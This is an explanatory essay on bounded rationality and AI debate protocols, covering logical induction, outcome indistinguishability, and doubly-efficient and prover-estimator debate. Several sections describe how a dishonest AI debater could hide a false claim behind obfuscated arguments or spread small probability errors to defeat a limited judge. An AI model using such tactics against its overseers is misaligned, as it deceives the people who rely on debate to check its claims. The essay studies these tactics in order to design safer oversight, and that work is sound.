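In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass describe a game in which a reasoner may do best by declining to answer. A player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. In ordinary game theory, where computation costs nothing, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But if testing the number costs more than the extra dollar for a correct answer, the player should not test it. Guessing beats passing only if the player is more than 99.9% sure.

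In the formal version of the game, the number lies between 2^100 and 2^101. Very short calculations carry no penalty, and longer ones, including a primality test, reduce the payoff by 2. Testing the number and answering correctly therefore earns 2 − 2 = 0. Always guessing "composite" would be right about 97% of the time but would lose about 27 per game on average. Passing earns 1 and is the best strategy.

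Primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Above roughly 2,900 bits, fewer than one random odd number in a thousand is prime, so answering "composite" without doing any work earns more than passing. The best strategy can therefore look exactly like laziness. Passing makes sense only because the rules reward it. A bounded debater likewise has no reason to admit ignorance if doing so always loses the debate.

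### A good program can have a bad run

Halpern and Pass use the same game to show that a program can be best on average without being best for any particular number. If the number is prime, the best program for that number prints "prime" and earns 2 without computing anything. Similarly, the best program for the debater looking for a memory bug would just print the forty bytes that trigger it, but nobody could reasonably expect the debater to have that program.

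Halpern and Pass point out that this comparison treats the player as already knowing whether the number is prime. To model a player who doesn't know, they treat "prime" and "composite" as two possible states of the world and give each a probability. This is a simple way to represent logical uncertainty, but the player still needs a reasonable starting probability.

Comparing methods over many cases is fairer, but a judge usually sees only one case. Suppose a careful debater misses a bug in 5% of programs and a careless one in 10%. A single miss then only doubles the odds that the debater was careless. Judges may draw a much stronger conclusion, since people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes.

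The philosopher David Thorstad argues for assessing a procedure and its result separately. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), he imagines someone who will book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. They reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and book a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150. On Simon's account, the booking is rational because a sensible procedure produced it. Thorstad thinks the procedure was rational but the booking wasn't, which explains why the person would switch if someone pointed out the better room.

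A judge could use the same distinction. The debater who searched carefully and missed the bug should get credit for its search, though the judge can still reject its answer if the bug turns up. The debater who only read the comments and happened to be right shouldn't get that credit, even if the judge accepts its answer.

### The regress objection

If thinking takes time and effort, so does thinking about how much to think. Thorstad uses the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. A person could pick an amount straight away, or first choose a method for deciding. That choice might deserve thought too, and so might the choice of how to make it. If each decision needs a calculation at the next level up to justify it, the person will never get as far as choosing an amount.

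Some economists have replied by adding levels indefinitely and looking for a point beyond which more levels change nothing. Thorstad doubts that this has much to do with the problems limited thinkers face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a satisfactory choice. But someone who does this still has to decide what counts as satisfactory and where to look first, so the regress seems to continue.

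Bounded optimality doesn't require a separate justification for each decision about how long to think, because the machine's program already determines that. Halpern and Pass likewise don't count the computation players would need to work out which machine is best. They say this is appropriate when players have enough experience to know how the machines behave. For an AI debater, training could supply that experience. Searching for a good program still takes computation, but the search happens before the debate and can serve many questions.

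Thorstad's own answer is that people face only the first few levels, and that each level has its own right answer. At the higher levels, this will usually be not to deliberate at all. In one example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad thinks that their reasoning about the price is faulty, but that their decision to trust quick reasoning may be sound, since checking every quick judgement would take too much effort.

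That seems to answer the regress well enough in theory. But in a debate, the judge has to decide which level to examine. The debater's search may have been poor even if its policy for choosing searches is excellent, and the judge has far less evidence about the policy.

### Who chooses the machine and the costs?

A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular machine, environment and measure of success, and almost any behavior can be justified by changing these. Halpern and Pass note that any strategy a computer can carry out becomes the best choice if the penalty for every alternative is high enough. For example, the debater who read only the comments made the best use of its hour if the penalty for reading the code itself was high enough.

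They reply that such costs are often real. People do stick with strategies they know are inferior, because switching takes effort. They also say that restrictions on behaviour are meant to come from specific, plausible assumptions about costs, such as the assumption that using memory is costly, and not from the framework alone.

Russell and Subramanian tried to make bounded optimality depend less on the particular machine. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Small differences in hardware don't matter under this looser standard, but *k* might be enormous, and someone still has to specify the environment and what counts as success. They also showed how to build a single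 program that handles many kinds of deadline, though it needs a machine about four times as fast.

A similar dispute arose over human reasoning. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objected that Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis as a method for researchers but sometimes claim that people are resource-rational. In their response to commentators, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) described the approach as a methodological advance for understanding how people think and how they could think better.

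A psychologist may reasonably adjust assumptions about the resources each mental operation uses until a model fits what people do. If a judge let debaters make such adjustments after the debate, the judge would end up finding every debater's reasoning rational. The judge should therefore specify the machine, the time limit and the resources each operation uses before the debate. The environment is harder to specify. Whether the debater should have spent its hour checking old routines or new ones depends on where bugs usually occur in similar programs, and the judge may have to ask the debaters about that too.

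### Better and worse inquiry

Thorstad's book *Inquiry under bounds* (2024) develops a general theory of how limited thinkers should investigate questions. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a post introducing the theory, it starts from the view that the right act is the one that promotes the most value, and this standard applies to inquiry because inquiry is an activity. Whether an inquirer is rational depends on how well it responds to its reasons. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* adds that a good theory must account for trade-offs and stakes. Other things being equal, people should think longer about important matters than about unimportant ones.

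Apparent mistakes can be rational. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* gives the example of anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from. Thorstad argues that anchoring can be rational when information is limited and there is little chance to get more. A judge who had learned a standard list of biases might still penalise a debater for anchoring.

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad also argues that rules for belief and rules for inquiry answer different questions. In the program case, one question is whether the debater should have been 99% confident given what its search had found, and another is whether it should have searched differently. A debater could search badly and still report the confidence that its findings support.

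On the standard theory of belief, an ideally rational thinker has probabilities that fit together perfectly and is certain of every logical truth. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), notes that most people would give an unproven theorem a probability of about 50%, which hardly seems irrational. Staffel argues that rationality comes in degrees. One can measure how close someone's degrees of belief are to the ideal, and closer ones are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

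For example, suppose a debater gives 70% to "the program is safe" and 50% to "the program is unsafe". These should add up to 100%. One way to score them is to add the squared errors, so that lower is better:

| Probabilities for safe and unsafe | Score if safe | Score if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 65% and 45% | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Each step towards 60% and 40% improves the score whether or not the program is safe. A judge who knows nothing about the program can therefore tell that the original probabilities were worse than they needed to be.

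But 50% and 50% also add up to 100%, as do 99% and 1%, so the judge learns nothing about the search from this check. The judge can't measure the debater's distance from the full ideal either, because an ideally rational debater would know for certain whether the program has a bug, and the judge doesn't know that. In a review of the book, Field (2021) asks whether an ideal that most people can't reach is worth bothering with. Logical induction replaces the full ideal with a standard for limited reasoners, based on whether a limited rival could exploit their beliefs.

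### What a judge could certify

To certify that a debater was bounded-optimal, a judge would have to know that no other program on the same machine does better. This is harder than the debater's own task, which is only to run a good program. A judge who knew the best program could run it instead of relying on the debater.

Showing that a debater fell short is easier. An opponent could offer a different search method, and the judge could try both on 100 programs, each with a planted bug. If the opponent's method found 60 of the bugs and the debater's found 40, the debater probably hadn't used its hour as well as it could. This test works only to the extent that planted bugs resemble real ones. And an opponent's failure to produce a better method may be weak evidence that the debater searched well, just as its failure to find a flaw in an argument may be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

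We can certify that a program uses limited computation well when the alternatives are few and well understood. In Russell and Subramanian's example with three procedures, anyone who knows each procedure's running time and quality can check which program is best. Primality testing is another case. In the most common randomised test, each round misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is less than one in a trillion. A judge who supplies the random numbers can count the rounds and repeat a few of them without knowing whether the number is prime.

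No such procedure exists for finding every memory bug in two million lines of code. The judge could draw up a checklist and confirm that the debater traced the routines that handle memory and ran the tests it reported. But an expert might do better by ignoring most of the list and spending the whole hour on one routine that looked wrong. A judge who relied on the checklist would then mark down the better debater.

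## Can beliefs be judged by whether a limited rival could exploit them?

A judge could also look only at the probabilities a debater reports and ignore how it searched. Bets are a natural way to test those probabilities. A debater who says that a program is 99% likely to be safe should be willing to bet at those odds, and a poor reasoner should lose money to a better one. Philosophers and mathematicians have used bets to define rational belief since about 1930. Their definition requires the reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no bounded reasoner does. More recent definitions limit what the other side of the bet can do.

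### Why ordinary probability asks too much

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them. After computing the digit, they should give the claim a probability of either 0 or 100%, although they have observed nothing new about the world. Their earlier doubt was logical uncertainty, because the answer already followed from the definition of pi.

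Probability theory does not allow that 10%. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. An implication with a true conclusion is always true, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument forces the probability to zero.

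The traditional defence of these rules is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But suppose our reasoner sells 10-cent tickets that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 buys the tickets and is certain to gain 90 cents on each. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The reasoner would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such bookie.

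Philosophers had proposed suspending the rule about implications until someone proves the implication in question. That permits the 10%, but it equally permits 3% or 85%.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept the betting test but limited the bookie. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives a sentence 75% will buy or sell shares at 75 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences before the prover reaches them.

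A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell. Its running time on day *n* can grow only polynomially with *n*. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" trades at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. These holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains at least 53 cents.

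Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. To make this precise, they value the trader's holdings from all its trades so far in every "world" still possible on each day, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that basic logic allows given the theorems proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys a share every day exploits the market, because once the prover reaches that sentence, each new share brings a sure profit of 50 cents.

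A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Valuing shares by possible worlds matters for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market that paid out only on proof would price whether a sentence is provable. When shares are valued by possible worlds, a trader can profit from two unprovable sentences if at least one of them must be true. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5, and once the prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

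Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It depends on a restriction: the amounts a trader buys and sells must change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys a sentence when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, there must then be a price in between at which it does neither. (This also handles awkward sentences such as "my price is below 50 cents", which would otherwise have no stable price.) The algorithm works as follows:

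1. It lists all the efficient traders and caps the losses of each one.
2. On day *n*, it combines the first *n* traders into a single fund, giving less weight to those later in the list.
3. It searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The fund's total profit can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. The fund always holds a fixed fraction of each trader's position, and the other traders in it can lose only about $2 between them, so if any single trader could make unlimited profits, the fund would too. Because the fund's profit is capped, no trader can make unlimited profits.

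Many properties follow from the criterion alone. If the digits of pi look random to any efficient trader, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits far beyond those computed so far. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling and make 5 cents per share on average. Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone can prove the individual instances. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. By day *n*, the market will assign a probability close to 1 to the program outputting 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, even if that run would not finish until long after day *n*.

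The third property is calibration. Among the sentences that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion of true ones converges, which it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe questions in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of pi decides every answer in a group. Giving 50% to each question is right, but the reasoner will look badly calibrated at the end of every large group. A judge who looked at a debater's record on 1,000 programs would face the same difficulty if all the programs had copied one memory routine.

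### Agents that test ambitious hypotheses

Logical induction covers beliefs but not choices, and a debater must also choose how to use its hour. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions and sees the reward only for the option it takes each time.

In their main example, the agent can take a fixed payment or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. As far as anyone knows, a reasoner that hasn't computed such a digit can only guess, so the bet is worth 0.5 on average. In each round the agent makes a choice and states the reward it expects. The theory compares it with a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational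 relative to that class if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** On average, in the long run, the agent's rewards are at least as high as it expected.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep trying its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those trials fall further and further short of the promises.

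Suppose the fixed payment is always 0.3. A lazy agent that always takes it and expects 0.3 meets the first condition. But suppose a hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. When the agent tries this, it earns 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and has to raise its estimate to at least 0.49. By the first condition, it must then actually earn that much, which it can do only by betting. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the same bet falls short by an average of 0.4 per trial, or about 40 after 100 trials, so the agent can reasonably ignore its promises most of the time.

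Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much go broke. A small allowance lets even those hypotheses bid again occasionally.

An agent of this kind can be constructed for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, whereas a bounded-optimal program may be very hard to find. But the agent is guaranteed to behave well only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent covering every hypothesis computable within a certain time bound needs slightly more time than that bound allows.

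### Predictions that pass every test in a class

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it means to say that one particular patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years, when that patient will either survive or not. Instead of a trader, they use tests that compare real patients and their real outcomes with the same kind of patients whose outcomes are drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. The predictions are good if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the two.

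More precisely, let *i* be a random individual, *o\** the real outcome and *õ* an outcome drawn from the prediction for *i*. A test *A* outputs 1 or 0. The predictor passes with error ε if, for every *A* in the class,

|Pr[*A*(*i*, *o\**) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *õ*) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The same definition works for bugs. Suppose a debater gives every program in some large collection a 10% chance of having a memory bug. One fifth of the programs use home-made memory routines, and 30% of those have bugs. If the test outputs 1 when a program has both a home-made routine and a bug, it will output 1 for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of real cases but 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of simulated ones. If ε is 1%, the debater fails. In a sample of 1,000 programs, a judge relying on the debater's estimate would expect 20 such cases and find about 60.

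A predictor can pass even if it can't determine the outcomes. If half of the programs have bugs and half don't, but no efficient test can separate the two groups, then predicting a 50% chance of bugs for every program passes. This matches the result that 10% is an acceptable prediction for a digit of pi, but it doesn't require an infinite sequence.

Dwork and colleagues also show how to build such a predictor. An auditor looks for a test that the current predictions fail, the predictor is corrected in the direction the test indicates, and the process repeats. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. If the tests use only individual cases and their predictions, the predictor's size grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². It can grow far faster if the tests may also query the predictor about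 other cases or read its code. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the predictor, because queries allow much stronger tests.

They also warn that a predictor can pass every test in the class even if its predictions are not close to the true probabilities, so it can be wrong in ways that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Good reasoning relative to a class of rivals

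In all three theories, a reasoner does well if no member of some limited class can beat it. The class consists of traders for Garrabrant and colleagues, hypotheses for Oesterheld and colleagues, and tests for Dwork and colleagues. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) connects this idea to prediction with expert advice, an established field that measures a forecaster against a pool of other predictors instead of against the truth.

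This explains why 10% can be the right probability that a digit of pi is 7, even when the digit is in fact 7. No rival who is also unable to compute such digits can profit by betting against these probabilities over many of them. A rival who can compute them will profit, but is outside the class. Similarly, "99% likely to be safe" is a reasonable verdict on the two-million-line program if nobody with about an hour of computing time could make money by betting against such verdicts.

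The choice of which rivals to include therefore determines what counts as good reasoning. The debater who read only the programmers' comments will pass if the class contains only rivals who read those comments, but no debater with an hour can be expected to pass if it contains rivals with a year of computing time. The natural choice is the class of all rivals that the debater's own machine could run in an hour, though the theorem about time bounds suggests that a debater would need more than an hour to be safe against all of them.

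### What a judge could check

Logical induction guarantees nothing about prices on any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A debater could therefore give absurd answers in every debate it takes part in without violating the criterion. Nor can a judge work out how long to wait before relying on the prices. If a program could compute how soon the price of any provable sentence must come close to $1, it could decide whether any given sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, which no program can do.

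Two recent papers make progress on neighbouring problems. Under an assumption from complexity theory, *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient algorithm for predicting sequences that efficient randomised programs generate. Earlier universal methods of this kind were uncomputable. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) studies a game in which a Skeptic bets against a Forecaster's claim about an average. It bounds the Skeptic's regret, which is the shortfall against the best fixed bet in hindsight, after any number *n* of rounds. A regret of about ln *n* is straightforward to achieve, and the paper examines when ln ln *n* is possible.

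Results like these allow a rough calculation for debate. Suppose a debater says that 1% of the programs it clears have bugs, and the real figure is 3%. A Skeptic who knew the real figure could expect to multiply its money by 100 after about 350 settled cases. A Skeptic who had to learn it, with a regret of ln *n* after *n* cases, would need about 860. If the debater's figure were correct, a Skeptic would have at most a 1% chance of ever making a gain that large, so the gain would be strong evidence against the debater. But neither work provides a logical inductor with a deadline. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction in its original form, with unlimited profit over unlimited time.

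Even with finite guarantees, a judge would learn about the debater's record and not about the answer in dispute. In a long sequence, a rival program that simply contains the answers to the first thousand questions does no harm, because it can profit only a thousand times. With a single question there is no such protection against a rival that happens to contain the answer. The theories exclude lucky rivals by averaging over many cases, so they have little to say about one case. (Work on heuristic estimators instead tries to assess a single estimate by the arguments behind it.)

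The judge also has to settle the bets. A theorem prover settles them in logical induction, and real outcomes settle them for Dwork and colleagues, but in a debate nobody may ever learn whether the program is safe. One kind of bet doesn't need settling, because the trader wins whatever the truth is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how much a trader could be sure of winning this way from a model's answers to related questions. Against the debater who gave 70% to "safe" and 50% to "unsafe", the trader is guaranteed about 4 cents in a market with a one-dollar subsidy, well over the 1 cent that counts as a failure. The judge can do this arithmetic unaided but, as with any check on whether probabilities add up, learns nothing from it about the search.

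Finally, a weak judge can't run the rivals. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues finds its prices by brute-force search, and a simple auditor for outcome indistinguishability tries every test in the class. Both would need far more computation than is available to a judge who can't redo one debater's hour of work.

### Letting the opponent play the rival

Debate already supplies a rival, so the judge doesn't need to search through all possible traders or tests if a trained opponent will look for the best one. For example, the opponent might say that the debater is overconfident about programs with custom memory routines. Finding that weakness could take a lot of work, but the judge can check it by counting cases in a collection of programs whose bugs are already known. The opponent is doing the auditor's job in the construction by Dwork and colleagues, and this seems to be the most practical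 use of these theories in debate.

Betting also lets an opponent use knowledge that it can't turn into an objection. In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 claims, the honest debater knows that exactly one claim is false but can't say which. If the dishonest debater is certain of every claim, the honest debater can sell it a share in each for $1, where a share pays $1 if the claim is true. The honest debater collects $1,024 and pays out $1,023. To avoid an expected loss, the dishonest debater would have to lower its average price to about 99.9 cents, which amounts to admitting that it expects one of the claims to be false.

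However, the honest debater can't collect its winnings until someone has settled all 1,024 claims. Betting removes the need to find the flaw, but the judge still has to do more checking than it has the resources to do.

An opponent's failure to make a profitable bet is also weaker evidence of sound beliefs than it seems. In logical induction, the reasoner has to withstand every efficient trader, including ones that nobody has thought of. A debate tests the reasoner against only one opponent, whose failure to find such a bet means little unless that opponent would probably have noticed any overconfidence.

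The balance of computing power also differs. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent is protected against hypotheses that need less computing time than it does. In a debate, the opponent usually has as much time as the debater, and a dishonest opponent can use all of it to make an honest claim laborious to defend. The rules of the debate therefore have to protect the debater against an opponent with similar computing time.

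## Which debate rules let a limited debater win with a true claim?

Debate rules protect an honest debater if they are complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater with a true claim can win, whatever its opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a false claim loses to an honest opponent. The 2018 theorem meets both conditions, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Rules that let an honest debater win with limited computation are harder to write.

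Researchers have since proposed three sets of rules that try to let a limited debater win with a true claim. In each, Alice makes a claim and Bob challenges it. The proofs model the judge's answers as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that the debaters and the judge can query but not look inside. A debater's query stands for predicting what a person would say, using what the debater learned in training. Only the judge's own queries take human time.

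### Writing out every step

The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call doubly-efficient debate are very simple:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the steps himself and comparing the results. This takes about as much computation as the argument contains, even if Alice used far more to construct her lie. If the conclusion is true and Alice has written every step correctly, Bob has no error to point to. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge answers at most one question, however large T is.

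Under these rules, every step has to be small enough for Bob to check. Obfuscated arguments therefore don't work, because they rely on steps that neither debater can evaluate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would normally have to read a whole AI-written draft to judge it, but in a debate the lawyer reads only the passage that Bob disputes. Alice doesn't have to explain how she came up with the contract. She can present it with an argument that it does what the client wants, and the theorem counts only the time needed to check that argument.

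These rules include cross-examination and let the judge read only selected parts of the record. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving method from the debate about primes. Alice states the contents of the computer's memory halfway through each disputed stretch of the calculation. Halving is safe for limited debaters here because Bob can run the calculation himself, but the judge has to read a full snapshot of the memory in every round.

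### When human judgement is noisy

Some steps have no fixed right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice's instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Competent people will sometimes disagree about whether a flaw is clear.

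Alice therefore gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose she says that 75% of people would call a study clearly flawed, and Bob objects. The judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

If Bob doesn't object, the debate still needs a definite answer to continue. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose honestly. If the result is 0.75 or less, they treat the study as flawed.

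Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a conclusion requires a yes on all of 1,000 judgements. If each has a 99.9% chance of a yes, the conclusion holds with probability 37%. At 99.8%, the probability is 14%. The raters would find it very hard to detect an error of a tenth of a percentage point in one judgement's probability, but together these errors change the result by 23 percentage points.

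The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by less than *K*δ. In the example, *K* is more than 230. If the conclusion depended instead on one randomly chosen judgement out of the 1,000, *K* would be about 1. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps.

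With a suitable *K*, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in the proof checker Lean. The number of human answers is "constant" in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the published protocol's constants and *K* equal to 1, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. A practical version would need much looser tolerances.

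*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same pointing method to work out how little of the record a judge needs to read. If Alice writes down the results of a million logical operations, Bob can give the location of any one of them in 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Reading at random saves little reading. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, a judge who does this and accepts being wrong a third of the time still needs about 17 bits.

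However, the debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debate would still work with limited debaters when the judge reads so little. The paper also measures the judge's effort by the number of bits read, but a person needs far longer to decide whether a study is flawed than to read one bit.

### When the argument is too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. In principle, people could check anything an AI system computes if someone translated it into small enough steps, but the translation may be enormously longer than the original. For example, a model might have learned a quick rule of thumb from all of its training data, and a justification that a person could follow might be as long as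 the data.

Expanding only the disputed parts of an argument saves work, but it lets Alice use an obfuscated argument again. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. If Alice instead writes out the first 1,000, lets Bob choose one, and writes out the 1,000 beneath it, she writes only 2,000. But Bob then has to choose among steps he may be unable to check.

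For the two-million-line program, doubly-efficient debate could confirm the debater's account of how it spent its hour, such as which routines it traced and what each test returned. It could confirm that the program is safe only if somebody had written a complete proof of its safety.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who splits up the question, and Bob is the estimator, who gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

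1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes. Alice receives a small reward that depends on how much probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, that exactly one is false). These imply a new probability for the question. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it has moved the other way, she loses the difference.
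4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the end, a person answers the last question, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the direction of Bob's error correctly.

In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice claims that the number has no factor in either of two ranges, and Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. He gives each claim a probability of 50% and rules out both being true, which is consistent with his initial certainty that the number is composite. Alice must then pick a range and say whether Bob's 50% is too high or too low. If she can only guess, she is as likely to gain half a point as to lose half a point, so her average gain is zero.

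This improves on the bets about the 1,024 claims because the judge settles only one claim. With the bets, the honest debater couldn't collect its winnings until someone had settled all of them. Bob doesn't need to know where the error is, as long as Alice doesn't know where his probabilities are wrong.

### Stability

A dishonest Bob can also use probabilities to hide his error. Suppose Alice's true claim depends on ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that each subclaim is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. This makes Alice's claim impossible, although Bob is only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. If Alice splits one subclaim into ten more, Bob can spread his 10% doubt over them and be only one point off on each. If she then splits one of those into ten, he is off by only a tenth of a point on each.

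Stability limits how much Bob can gain this way. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If ten subclaims are all necessary, ρ is 10. If the conclusion depends on a clear majority of the subclaims, ρ is much smaller, no matter how many subclaims there are.

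The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ in each round, up to 1 in the last. Suppose the rules use a ρ of 4 and there are three rounds of splitting. An honest Bob then concedes Alice's starting reward for a correct answer, which is 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. The dishonest Bob with the ten subclaims concedes only 0.001 at the end, so he does better by lying. If the rules use a ρ of 10, an honest Bob concedes 0.0001 and the dishonest Bob still concedes 0.001, so Bob does better by being honest.

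The completeness guarantee therefore requires that Alice know the answer to every subclaim and that her decomposition be as stable as the rules assume. With *d* rounds of splitting, she can then earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability slightly differently in an earlier version of the paper, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

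### What counts as comparable effort

The soundness guarantee doesn't depend on stability. For any strategy that Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. If Alice is right about 70% of questions, she can earn only about 70% of what she could earn by being right about all of them.

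According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob can do this "using computational effort comparable to" that of a dishonest Alice. This clause amounts to a standard of good reasoning under limits: Bob's probabilities have to be good enough that Alice, with her resources, can't find errors in them that benefit her on average. They don't have to match the truth, which both debaters may be unable to find. The proof uses a version of outcome indistinguishability, the standard that Dwork and colleagues proposed for predictions, with tests that a debater like Alice could carry out. By this standard, 50% is a good answer for each range of possible factors, just as 10% was a good answer for an unknown digit of pi. The clause also suggests that a bounded reasoner should be able to withstand rivals of roughly its own ability.

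The proof builds Bob by repeated correction, much as Dwork and colleagues build their predictor. Every correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too much larger than Alice, but training would have to find him.

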